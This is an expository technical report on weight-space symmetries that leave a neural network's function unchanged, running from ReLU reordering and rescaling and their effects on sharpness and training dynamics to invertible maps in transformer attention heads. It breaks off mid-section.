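# Weight-space symmetries that leave a neural network's function unchanged

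## Parameters, functions and what counts as a symmetry

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights and biases. Together these parameters define one point in a space with as many dimensions as there are parameters, seven for the toy network below and billions for a large language model. Training moves this point until the function is useful. Many points give exactly the same function, and much of this redundancy follows a regular pattern in which a change to some weights cancels a change to others before either reaches the output. Such a transformation is called a parameter symmetry, by analogy with the 120-degree turn that leaves an equilateral triangle looking the same. Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the simplest case, the reordering of neurons, in 1990, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys later work.

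### Layers, neurons and training

Networks consist of layers. A layer takes a vector x and computes σ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of biases, and σ is the activation function, applied to each entry of Wx + b. Each row of W, together with its bias, belongs to one neuron, and the neuron's output is a single number called its activation. Neurons between the input and the output are called hidden neurons. A widely used activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

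A network with one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output computes

f(x) = v₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + c

and has seven parameters. In general a layer with n inputs and m neurons contributes m(n + 1) of them.

Training reduces the loss, a measure of the network's error. The loss is commonly the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct answers on a set of examples. Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The starting parameters are chosen at random (random initialization), partly because two hidden neurons with identical weights would receive identical updates and stay identical. So two training runs on the same data with different random draws start with different parameters and generally finish with different parameters.

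### From parameters to functions

The realization map takes a point θ in parameter space to the function the network computes there. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) studies this map for ReLU networks through its fibers. The fiber of a function is the set of all parameter settings that compute it. Even a single neuron, ReLU(ax + b) with parameters (a, b), has fibers of different sizes. Only the pair (2, 1) gives ReLU(2x + 1), so that function's fiber is one point. Every pair with a = 0 and b ≤ 0 gives the zero function, so its fiber is a half-line.

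The literature uses groups to describe the pattern inside a fiber. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two members into a member of the set. One member, the identity, leaves every member unchanged when combined with it, and every member has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The nonzero real numbers under multiplication are an example, with 1 as the identity and 1/g as the inverse of g. A group acts on a space when each member g maps the space to itself, the identity leaves every point in place, and applying g′ and then g has the same effect as applying gg′.

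The two-layer network y = w₂w₁x has two real parameters. The nonzero reals act on them by g·(w₂, w₁) = (w₂/g, gw₁). The orbit of a point is the set of points the group can move it to. The orbit of (2, 3) is the hyperbola w₂w₁ = 6, which is also the whole fiber of the function 6x, meaning the set of all parameters that give that function. Fibers can also be larger than orbits. For example, the fiber of the zero function consists of both coordinate axes, but the orbit of (0, 0) is only that point.

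A group action on the parameters is a parameter symmetry when

f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every group member g, every parameter setting θ and every input x.

Zhao and colleagues call this a functional symmetry, and this report uses "symmetry" in that sense throughout. Every orbit therefore lies inside a single fiber. The equation must hold for every θ, which rules out changes that preserve the function only at particular settings. In the seven-parameter network, for example, if w₁ = 0 and b₁ = −1, the first neuron outputs zero for every input, so changing v₁ has no effect. Changing v₁ is still not a symmetry, because it alters the function of almost every other network of the same shape. Parameters are identifiable up to a group when any two settings that compute the same function lie in the same orbit of the group.

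### The linear network

The cleanest example has two layers of matrices and no activation function: f(x) = W₂·W₁·x, where W₁ turns n inputs into h hidden values and W₂ turns those into m outputs. Choose any invertible h×h matrix g, replace W₁ by gW₁ and W₂ by W₂g⁻¹. Then

(W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁)x = W₂(g⁻¹g)W₁x = W₂W₁x.

If the first layer also adds a bias b₁, replacing b₁ with gb₁ preserves the cancellation. The invertible h×h matrices form the general linear group GL(h), so this symmetry has h² continuous directions. Without biases, a network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden values and 100 outputs has 20,000 weights. Its function depends only on the 10,000 entries of the product W₂W₁, so training data can determine at most that product. The symmetry accounts for the other 10,000 dimensions.

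Statisticians met the same difficulty much earlier in factor analysis, which explains many measured variables by a few unseen ones. They call it the "rotation problem". The notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) draws this comparison.

GL(h) can turn any pair of matrices into any other pair with the same product in only two cases. Either h equals the rank of the product, meaning the number of independent directions in its output, or the product is an invertible square matrix, in which case the hidden layer can be any width. In all other cases the fiber contains pairs of differing ranks, and GL(h) cannot move between them because multiplying by an invertible matrix never changes the rank of W₁ or W₂. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) makes this point about the set of optimal solutions to a linear regression task, where describing the whole set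 requires several extra free matrices. A theorem in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) implies that the fiber of a two-layer network has two separate pieces when h equals the rank of the product, and is connected otherwise. The hyperbola in the previous example, with its two branches, is the smallest fiber that splits this way.

The transformation changes the hidden values. Let W₁ and W₂ both be the 2×2 identity matrix, and let g add the second coordinate to the first. On the input (1, 2), the hidden layer changes from (1, 2) to (3, 2), while the output remains (1, 2). This matters when interpreting individual weights or hidden neurons. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the general principle that a quantity that changes under a function-preserving transformation is a property of the chosen parameters, not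 of the learned function. If hidden unit 37 responds to a particular face in a network that allows this kind of transformation, an equivalent network exists in which no single unit does.

### Four things that are not parameter symmetries

People easily confuse the definition above with weaker conditions, or with conditions on something other than the parameters.

**Preserving the loss.** Trager and colleagues write the loss as a map from parameters to functions followed by a map from functions to numbers. Any parameter transformation that preserves the function therefore preserves the loss, but the converse fails. Zhao and colleagues give an example from self-supervised learning, in which a network trains without labels by comparing its outputs for pairs of inputs. In their example, the network is f(x) = Wx and the loss depends only on the inner products f(x)ᵀf(x′). If g is a rotation, replacing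 W with gW rotates every output by g. This preserves the inner products, and so the loss, but it changes the outputs, so the transformation is only a loss symmetry.

Parameter settings that compute the same function are guaranteed to have the same loss only if the loss depends on the parameters through the function alone. Weight decay, a standard penalty on the sum of the squared weights, violates this condition. In the network w₂w₁x, the settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) compute the same function, but their sums of squared weights are 13 and 37.

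Whether a change is a symmetry also depends on which values count as the network's output. Many classifiers end with the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. This shift is a symmetry only if the output is the probabilities rather than the scores.

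**Preserving outputs on a batch.** A data-dependent symmetry keeps the outputs the same on a given set of inputs and promises nothing elsewhere. These are much more plentiful. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, construct a large family for a two-layer network Uσ(VX) with H hidden neurons and a batch X of k inputs, where H is larger than k:

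1. Pick k hidden neurons whose activations on the k inputs form an invertible k×k matrix.
2. Change the incoming and outgoing weights of the remaining H − k neurons by any amounts at all.
3. Solve a linear system for new outgoing weights of the k chosen neurons, so that they cancel the resulting change in the outputs. Because the matrix is invertible, exactly one solution exists.

With 1,000 hidden neurons and a batch of 100 inputs, this lets nine-tenths of the parameter dimensions vary without changing the network's outputs on the batch. On a 101st input, the old and new networks will generally give different outputs. A year earlier, the survey by Zhao and colleagues had listed as unknown whether data-dependent symmetries existed for batches of more than one input. The construction stops working once the batch has as many inputs as the layer has neurons, and an ordinary training set usually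 has far more.

**Reaching the same accuracy.** Two networks can have the same accuracy, the share of test examples they get right, while computing different functions. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on XOR, the task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Gradient descent from random initializations produced six distinct solutions in two families. Both families solve the task, but they compute different functions because the four input points don't determine the output on the rest of the plane. No parameter symmetry can turn a network from one family into a network from the other. Similarly, equal test accuracy alone is no evidence that two large networks from separate training runs are rearranged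 copies of each other.

**Input symmetries.** A photograph of a cat shifted a few pixels to the left is still a photograph of a cat. Convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image, build some of this translation symmetry into their architecture. This kind of symmetry transforms the input while the parameters stay fixed, so f(θ, Tx) = f(θ, x) for a shift T. A parameter symmetry instead transforms the parameters for a fixed input. Some transformations change both. For a single linear layer WX, replacing W by Wg⁻¹ and the data X by gX leaves the output the same, but replacing W alone would alter the function.

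### What an activation function takes away

Practical networks put an activation function between the two matrices, and the cancellation of g⁻¹ against g then no longer goes through, because σ stands between them. The transformation of the first layer has to pass through σ and come out as some invertible matrix that the second layer can undo. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, state the condition: if invertible matrices A and B satisfy σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector z, then

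W₂σ(W₁x) = W₂B⁻¹σ(AW₁x),

and the pair (W₂B⁻¹, AW₁) computes the same function as (W₂, W₁). When σ does nothing, B = A always works, and the linear case returns.

For ReLU, most matrices fail the condition. For example, suppose A rotates the plane by 45 degrees counterclockwise. It sends z = (0, −1) to roughly (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). Without the rotation, ReLU turns (0, −1) into (0, 0), and any matrix B sends (0, 0) to (0, 0), so no B satisfies the condition for this A. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which matrices satisfy the condition for a range of activation functions. For ReLU, these are only reorderings of the neurons, positive rescalings of individual neurons, and combinations of the two.

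They also tested this on a trained five-layer image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color pictures in ten classes. They transformed the weights and biases of one layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs (passes through the data). The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. This is what the mathematics implies, because the later layers can undo a reordering and rescaling exactly, but almost surely no matrix in the next layer can undo a random rotation on all inputs.

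A hidden layer of 100 neurons has 10,000 continuous directions of symmetry in the linear case. With ReLU it has 100, one rescaling factor per neuron, along with the 100! possible orderings of the neurons.

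## Reordering and rescaling neurons

A network with one hidden layer of h neurons computes f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. The usual activation functions σ are pointwise, meaning they apply the same scalar function to every neuron's input. For any such σ, reordering the hidden neurons along with their weights and biases leaves f unchanged.

### Reordering

A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and each column, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a vector by P puts its entries in a new order. Multiplying by the transpose Pᵀ puts them back, so PᵀP is the identity matrix. Since σ acts on every entry alike, it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before it or after it: σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). Now replace W₁ by PW₁, b₁ by Pb₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ, and leave b₂ alone:

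W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Each row of W₁ holds a hidden neuron's incoming weights, and the matching column of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. Permuting the rows and columns in the same way changes the neurons' order, but each neuron keeps its own weights. Ten hidden neurons have 10! = 3,628,800 orderings.

Hecht-Nielsen's 1990 paper on this symmetry also concluded that a search for good weights need not cover the whole parameter space. As Zhao and colleagues recount, he constructed a cone that contains a reordered copy of every two-layer network and takes up 1/h of the space. He also proved that a minimal search set exists, in which no two points are copies of each other. Requiring the biases to increase from each neuron to the next gives such a set, apart from ties, and it takes up 1/h! of the space.

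### Rescaling

For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), because both sides equal zero when z is negative and cz when z is positive. The rule fails for negative c. With c = −1 and z = −1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

Let D be a diagonal matrix whose entries c₁, …, c_h are all positive. Then ReLU(Dz) = D·ReLU(z), and

W₂D⁻¹ReLU(DW₁x + Db₁) + b₂ = W₂ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Rescaling a neuron means multiplying its incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c. Each neuron has its own factor, which can vary continuously.

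Both symmetries are easy to check by hand on the network f(x) = 2[x − 1]₊ − 3[2x + 1]₊, which has two hidden neurons and no output bias. Here [z]₊ means ReLU(z). The table lists three parameter settings and the output of each at x = 3.

| Setting | Incoming weights | Biases | Outgoing weights | Output at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2 | −1, 1 | 2, −3 | 2·2 − 3·7 = −17 |
| Neurons swapped | 2, 1 | 1, −1 | −3, 2 | −3·7 + 2·2 = −17 |
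| Neuron 2[x − 1]₊ rescaled by 4 | 4, 2 | −4, 1 | 0.5, −3 | 0.5·8 − 3·7 = −17 |

The bias must be rescaled along with the incoming weight. If it stays at −1, the neuron becomes 0.5[4x − 1]₊, and the output at x = 3 is 5.5 − 21 = −15.5. A ReLU neuron with incoming weight w and bias b switches on or off at x = −b/w, and this point stays the same only if w and b are multiplied by the same factor. The correct rescaling keeps it at x = 1, while the faulty one moves it to x = 0.25.

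### The intertwiner group

Other activation functions allow other transformations, but all must satisfy the condition from the previous section, σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. The invertible n×n matrices A that satisfy it for some invertible B form what Godfrey and colleagues call the intertwiner group of σ on n neurons.

B can be computed from A. Substituting each column of the identity matrix I for z gives σ(A) = Bσ(I), where σ acts on every entry of the matrix. So B = σ(A)σ(I)⁻¹ whenever σ(I) is invertible, as it is for every activation function in the table below. For ReLU, σ(I) = I, so B is A with any negative entries set to zero.

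The table follows theirs but adds a row for tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. P is any permutation matrix and D is a diagonal matrix.

| Activation function | Matrices A in the group | Matrix B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, σ(z) = z | All invertible matrices | A |
| ReLU | PD, with positive entries in D | A |
| Leaky ReLU (a small positive slope for negative inputs) | PD, with positive entries in D | A |
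| GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | P only | A |
| Sigmoid (an S-shaped function from 0 to 1) | P only | A |
| Tanh | PD, with entries 1 or −1 in D | A |
| Gaussian, proportional to exp(−z²/2) | PD, with entries 1 or −1 in D | A with every entry made positive |
| Power, σ(z) = zᵈ with d ≥ 2 | PD, with nonzero entries in D | A with every entry raised to the power d |

The last two rows show why the definition needs a separate B. The Gaussian has the same value at z and −z, so flipping the sign of a neuron's incoming weights and bias requires no change to its outgoing weights. With σ(z) = z², tripling the incoming weights and bias requires dividing the outgoing weights by nine.

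Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together leaves the network's function unchanged. Zhao and colleagues credit this symmetry to a 1993 paper by Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen. Any combination of sign flips can be paired with any reordering, so a tanh network with h hidden neurons has up to 2ʰ·h! equivalent weight settings. That is 8 for two neurons and about 10¹⁸⁸ for a hundred.

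In a deeper network each hidden layer has its own matrix. Godfrey and colleagues prove by induction on depth that the following replacement leaves the function unchanged, where φ(A) denotes the B belonging to A and there are k layers:

- W₁ becomes A₁W₁ and b₁ becomes A₁b₁.
- Wᵢ becomes AᵢWᵢφ(Aᵢ₋₁)⁻¹ and bᵢ becomes Aᵢbᵢ, for each later hidden layer i.
- W_k becomes W_kφ(A_{k−1})⁻¹, and the output bias stays the same.

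Each reordering or rescaling matrix cancels at the next layer, so the matrices for different layers can be chosen independently. A network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 ReLU neurons has 150 scale factors and 100!·50! possible orderings.

### Why a pointwise activation allows so little

In every row of the table except the identity, A only reorders the neurons and multiplies each by a factor. Godfrey and colleagues prove that this holds for any pointwise σ that is neither constant nor linear and is differentiable except at finitely many points.

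The proof needs only one derivative. Written out for a single entry i, the condition σ(Az) = Bσ(z) is

σ(aᵢ₁z₁ + … + aᵢₙzₙ) = bᵢ₁σ(z₁) + … + bᵢₙσ(zₙ).

Differentiating with respect to zⱼ gives

aᵢⱼσ′(aᵢ₁z₁ + … + aᵢₙzₙ) = bᵢⱼσ′(zⱼ).

Suppose row i of A had two nonzero entries, aᵢⱼ and aᵢₖ. If we hold zⱼ fixed and vary zₖ, the right side stays the same while the argument of σ′ on the left takes every real value. Then σ′ would be constant and σ would be a straight line, which contradicts its nonlinearity. So each row of A has at most one nonzero entry. Since A is invertible, each row has exactly one, and these entries lie in different columns. A is therefore a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix.

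No weighted sum of the ReLU outputs [z₁]₊ and [z₂]₊ can reproduce [z₁ + z₂]₊. The function [z₁ + z₂]₊ has its crease along the line z₁ + z₂ = 0, while any weighted sum of [z₁]₊ and [z₂]₊ has creases only along the axes.

The remaining question is which numbers c have an m such that σ(cz) = m·σ(z) for all z. For the sigmoid, let z grow without bound. If c is positive, both σ(cz) and σ(z) approach 1, so m = 1. The sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so c = 1 too. If c is negative, σ(cz) approaches 0 while m·σ(z) approaches m, so m would have to be 0, and B would not be invertible. For tanh, tanh(cz) approaches 1 or −1 depending on the sign of c, so m is 1 or −1, and comparing the slopes at z = 0 gives c = m.

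GELU multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. By a similar argument, only c = 1 works for GELU, although its graph nearly coincides with ReLU's away from zero. To measure how far GELU is from having the rescaling symmetry, Godfrey and colleagues computed the root-mean-square difference between GELU(cX) and c·GELU(X) for a standard normal X. For large c it grows like 0.127c, which is roughly a fifth of the typical size of c·GELU(X), about 0.65c. Rescaling a GELU neuron therefore changes its output noticeably, and an alignment method that can safely remove scale factors from a ReLU network would lose information by removing them from a GELU network. Gated neurons, common in transformers, are a partial exception because they multiply two signals together.

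Activation functions that are not pointwise can preserve many more symmetries. Zhao and colleagues list the radial activation σ(z) = g(‖z‖)z, which scales the whole vector by a factor that depends on its length. Every rotation and reflection of the hidden layer is a symmetry of this activation, because these don't change the vector's length. Normalization layers add another kind of symmetry. Batch normalization shifts and scales each neuron's input to have mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch, so multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by a positive number has no effect, even without adjusting the outgoing weights.

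### What rescaling changes

A single ReLU neuron without a bias, f(x) = v·ReLU(wx), is the smallest case that shows the effects of rescaling. If it is trained on the single input x = 1 with target 2, the loss for positive w and v is ½(vw − 2)². Every positive pair with vw = 2 has zero loss and computes the same function. Examples are (w, v) = (1, 2), (√2, √2) and (0.1, 20), whose squared norms, w² + v², are 5, 4 and about 400.

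Rescaling also changes the gradients. The loss L satisfies L(cw, v/c) = L(w, v) for every c, and differentiating this equation shows that rescaling multiplies the gradient for the incoming weight by 1/c and the gradient for the outgoing weight by c. Copies that compute the same function therefore learn at different speeds. Suppose the target in the example changes from 2 to 3, and gradient descent takes one step of size 0.001. The step moves the output at x = 1 from 2 to about 2.005 if the weights start at (1, 2), and to about 2.4 if they start at (0.1, 20).

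The second derivatives change too, and they have caused the most argument. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, a common measure of how sharp a minimum is. In the example it equals w² + v² at every minimum, so it is 5, 4 and about 400 for the three copies. A conjecture going back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) is that networks at flat minima generalize better to new data.

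In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used rescaling to argue against several versions of the conjecture that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones. They showed that any minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled to push the Hessian's largest eigenvalue above any chosen bound. A nonzero Hessian at a minimum has a positive diagonal entry γ, and the largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry. The rescaling multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number c and divides its outgoing weights by c. This turns γ into γ/c² if it belongs to an incoming weight, or γc² if it belongs to an outgoing one, so a small enough or large enough c makes it exceed the bound. The rescaled network generalizes exactly as well as the original because it computes the same function. In deeper networks,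 they could make many eigenvalues large at once.

Rescaling also undermines two other measures of flatness. One is the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within ε of its value there. For ReLU networks with nonzero weights, this region stretches along the whole orbit, so its volume is always infinite and can't be used to compare minima. The other measure, ε-sharpness, is based on the highest loss within distance ε of the minimum. Rescaling can shrink the first layer until its norm is ε, so that the neighborhood includes a network whose first layer is zero. That network's output is constant, so the highest loss nearby is at least that of the best constant prediction. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar failure for a version of ε-sharpness that searches only a random subspace.

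The result is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. The paper shows that a sharp minimum with good generalization exists, but it accepts the empirical finding that, among the minima training actually reaches, the flatter ones tend to generalize better. Rescaling also cannot bring the sharpness of the ReLU minimum in the example below 4. To get flatter minima, the paper uses a different parametrization, weight normalization, which writes a weight vector as a length times a direction, s·v/‖v‖. Changing the length of v then has no effect on the function, so a minimum can be made as flat or as sharp in v as one likes.

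One reply is to make the flatness measure invariant to rescaling. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes multiplying the curvature by the squared norm of the weights. In the example, the second derivative with respect to w is v², and w²v² is 4 for all three copies. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) extends this idea to a measure for a chosen layer and proves that it does not change under rescalings in which all weights entering the same neuron of that layer share a factor. Rescaling the neurons of the layer below by unequal amounts breaks that condition, so the theorem covers only part of the symmetry. Invariance also answers only the objection that flatness was ill-defined, and experiments are needed to test whether the measure predicts performance on new data.

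The same difficulty arises in newer work on uncertainty. The Laplace approximation estimates how confident a trained network should be from the curvature at its final weights and a "prior precision", a number that sets how strongly the prior favors weights near zero. A common recipe chooses this number from the training data. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* works out the one-neuron case and finds that the chosen precision depends on w² + v². With the inputs and noise scaled so that the one remaining constant is 1, the formula gives 0.24 for (w, v) = (√2, √2), 0.19 for (1, 2) and 0.0025 for (0.1, 20), so identical predictors receive different error bars. The paper proposes rescaling every neuron to a standard ratio of incoming to outgoing norm before computing the curvature.

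### Weight decay and the choice of scale

Training does not treat all rescaled copies equally, and weight decay is the simplest reason. Let p be the norm of a neuron's incoming weights and q the norm of its outgoing weights. Rescaling by c changes their contribution to the penalty from p² + q² to

c²p² + q²/c².

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c⁴ = q²/p², so the penalty is smallest at c = √(q/p). Both norms then equal √(pq), and the sum of their squares is 2pq.

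The neuron 2[x − 1]₊ from the earlier example has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 2. If weight decay excludes the bias, as it does in many training setups, the rescaling factor that minimizes the squared norm is √2. The neuron becomes √2[√2 x − √2]₊, and its squared norm falls from 5 to 4. If weight decay includes the bias, the incoming norm is √2 instead of 1, the best factor is about 1.19, and the squared norm falls from 6 to about 5.66.

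A network at a minimum of loss plus weight decay must therefore have every neuron balanced, because otherwise a slight rescaling would lower the penalty without changing the loss. *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) sums this condition over the neurons in a layer. Without biases, all the weight matrices of a deep ReLU network have the same norm at such a minimum. If the network has biases and they are also decayed, the squared norm of each weight matrix equals the squared norm of the previous matrix plus that of the previous layer's biases, so the norms grow from layer to layer.

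### What gradient descent conserves

Without weight decay the loss is flat along each orbit, and the starting point decides which copy training reaches. This is easiest to see for gradient flow, the idealization of gradient descent in which the steps become infinitely small and the parameters move along a smooth curve with velocity −∇L. Let w now be the vector of a neuron's incoming weights, together with its bias, and v the vector of its outgoing weights. Rescaling leaves the loss alone, so L(cw, v/c) = L(w, v) for every positive c. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

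w·∂L/∂w − v·∂L/∂v = 0.

Under gradient flow dw/dt = −∂L/∂w and dv/dt = −∂L/∂v, and hence

d/dt (‖w‖² − ‖v‖²) = −2(w·∂L/∂w − v·∂L/∂v) = 0.

A neuron's imbalance, the difference between the squared norms of its incoming and outgoing weights, stays constant during training by gradient flow. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved this in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* for every hidden neuron of a fully connected network with linear, ReLU or leaky ReLU activations. Their proof applies the chain rule through the network, so it also covers z = 0, where ReLU has no derivative. For convolutional networks, they proved the result for whole layers rather than individual neurons.

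Two adjacent linear layers satisfy a stronger law, in which the entire h×h matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant. The matrix is symmetric, so this gives h(h + 1)/2 separate conserved quantities, or 5,050 for a layer of 100 neurons. A ReLU layer of the same width has 100, one for each scale factor. Reorderings and sign flips give no conserved quantities because they are discrete, with no continuous parameter to differentiate.

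Each scaling orbit contains exactly one copy of the network with a given value of the conserved imbalance. As c runs from 0 to infinity, c²‖w‖² − ‖v‖²/c² increases continuously from minus infinity to infinity, so it takes each value exactly once. In the one-neuron example with vw = 2, an imbalance of 0 gives w = v = √2, and an imbalance of −3 gives w = 1 and v = 2.

Gradient flow preserves the initial differences between the layers' squared norms, so the layers are "automatically balanced", in the words of the paper's subtitle, only in the sense that a small fixed difference matters less as the weights grow. In an experiment that shows this, Du and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network on 1,000 data points for 10,000 steps of ordinary gradient descent. In one run, all weights had the same initial variance, which gives the three matrices expected squared norms of 10, 1 and 0.1 because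 of their different sizes. After training, the squared norms were 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. The gap between the first two matrices went from about 9 to 9.85, while their ratio fell from 10 to 1.2. In a second run with equal initial norms of about 0.1, the matrices finished at 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68.

Conservation can also prevent a neuron's outgoing weight from changing sign. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) considers networks with one output, where each neuron has a single outgoing weight and starts balanced. An outgoing weight could then change sign only by passing through zero, and the neuron's incoming weights would all have to be zero at the same moment. The proof rules this out, so a neuron that initially adds to the output never starts subtracting from it.

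Weight decay breaks the conservation law. A decay term of strength λ adds −λw and −λv to the two velocities, so the imbalance shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt). *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) gives the corresponding result for tensor networks, models built by multiplying arrays of numbers.

### Finite steps and other optimizers

Real training takes steps of some size η, and the law then holds only approximately. Expanding the squares after one step of gradient descent, the terms proportional to η cancel by the same identity as before. What is left is exact:

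new imbalance = old imbalance + η²(‖∂L/∂w‖² − ‖∂L/∂v‖²).

In the one-neuron example the two gradients are rv and rw, where r = vw − 2 is the error, so each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²r². As long as ηr is small, the neuron moves slowly towards balance. Sharpness in this example is lowest at balance, so the neuron also moves towards flatter copies. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyses a similar two-factor model and describes the effect as a systematic flattening. It also recounts a theorem by Kreisler and colleagues that, for products of single numbers, gradient descent steadily lowers the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current point.

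With small steps the total drift is small, because the error r goes to zero before many terms in η² have accumulated. Large steps can cause more drift. Gradient descent is unstable at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, so the parameters bounce around it, and while they do, r stays away from zero and the imbalance keeps shrinking. In the example, the copy (0.1, 20) is unstable for any step size above about 0.005, while the balanced copy is stable up to 0.5. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) gives an approximate account for deep linear networks in which the drift stops once the sharpness falls to 2/η. Training then usually ends at partial balance, and reaches full balance only at one critical step size. The paper presents this as a leading-order description, not a theorem about actual training runs.

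Batch noise is a further source of drift in stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Even at a minimum of the average loss, the gradients from individual batches can be nonzero. For linear networks, *Learning the identity* (2026) derives that this process favors copies in which the expected squared gradient norm is the same for adjacent layers. This agrees with the exact formula above, whose correction term vanishes when the two gradients have equal norm. Equal gradients and equal weights coincide in the one-neuron example, but they need not in general. A network trained with both batch noise and weight decay presumably ends up at a compromise between these two conditions.

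Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size, which breaks the conservation law even for tiny steps. For factorizing a matrix into two, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) proves that the imbalance does not drift when all entries share one scale, but can drift otherwise. In an extreme version of Adam, every weight moves at the same speed regardless of its gradient's size. Suppose the one-neuron example starts at (0.1, 1.1), where the imbalance is −1.2. Gradient flow keeps that imbalance and ends near (1.22, 1.64). If both weights grow at equal speed, v − w stays at 1 instead, and training ends at (1, 2), with an imbalance of −3. The same paper finds that Muon and Shampoo, two optimizers that transform the gradient as a whole matrix, also build up imbalance. Muon still recovers the target matrix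 almost exactly, so a good solution does not require balance.

None of these effects depends on the order of the neurons. The sum of squared weights is the same for all h! orderings, and gradient descent and Adam both apply the same update rule to every neuron. If two runs use the same batches and the same initial weights, except that neurons 3 and 7 are swapped in one of them, their networks differ only by that swap at every step. Random initialization normally draws the weights of all the neurons in a layer from the same distribution, so training is equally likely to produce any ordering of a given trained network.

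## Invertible maps in attention heads and the residual stream

Transformers, the architecture behind current large language models, have several places where no pointwise activation function separates two weight matrices. As in a linear network, multiplying one of these matrices by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the network's function unchanged, because the two factors cancel. A ReLU layer allows only reordering and rescaling of its neurons.

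### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of d numbers for each token. The starting vector is the token's column in the embedding matrix. Each block of the network computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, so x becomes x + f(x). The running vector x is called the residual stream, and the path that carries the old x into the sum is the residual connection. After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

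Each block is either attention, which moves information between tokens, or an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a network with one hidden layer that processes each token separately. A normalization step brings the stream vector to a standard size before each block and again before the unembedding.

An attention block contains several heads. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the normalized vector xᵢ of token i:

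qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kᵢ = W_K xᵢ, vᵢ = W_V xᵢ.

The query, key and value vectors each have d_h entries, where d_h is usually much smaller than d. The score between tokens i and j is qᵢᵀkⱼ/√d_h. For each i, softmax turns the scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ that sum to 1 over j. The head then adds W_O(Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ) to the residual stream, where W_O is its output matrix.

### Two cancelling matrices in every head

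Queries and keys affect the rest of the network only through their dot products. Pick any invertible d_h×d_h matrix A, replace W_Q by AW_Q and W_K by A⁻ᵀW_K, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of A. Then

(Aq)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀk) = qᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀk = qᵀk,

and every score stays the same. For example, let q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), and let A send (s, t) to (2s, s + t). The new query is (2, 3) and the new key is (1, 1). Both pairs have dot product 5, but the angle between query and key has shrunk from 45 degrees to about 11.

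A second invertible matrix B cancels between values and output. Replace W_V by BW_V and W_O by W_OB⁻¹. The attention weights are plain numbers, so B passes through the weighted sum:

W_OB⁻¹ Σⱼ aᵢⱼBvⱼ = W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ.

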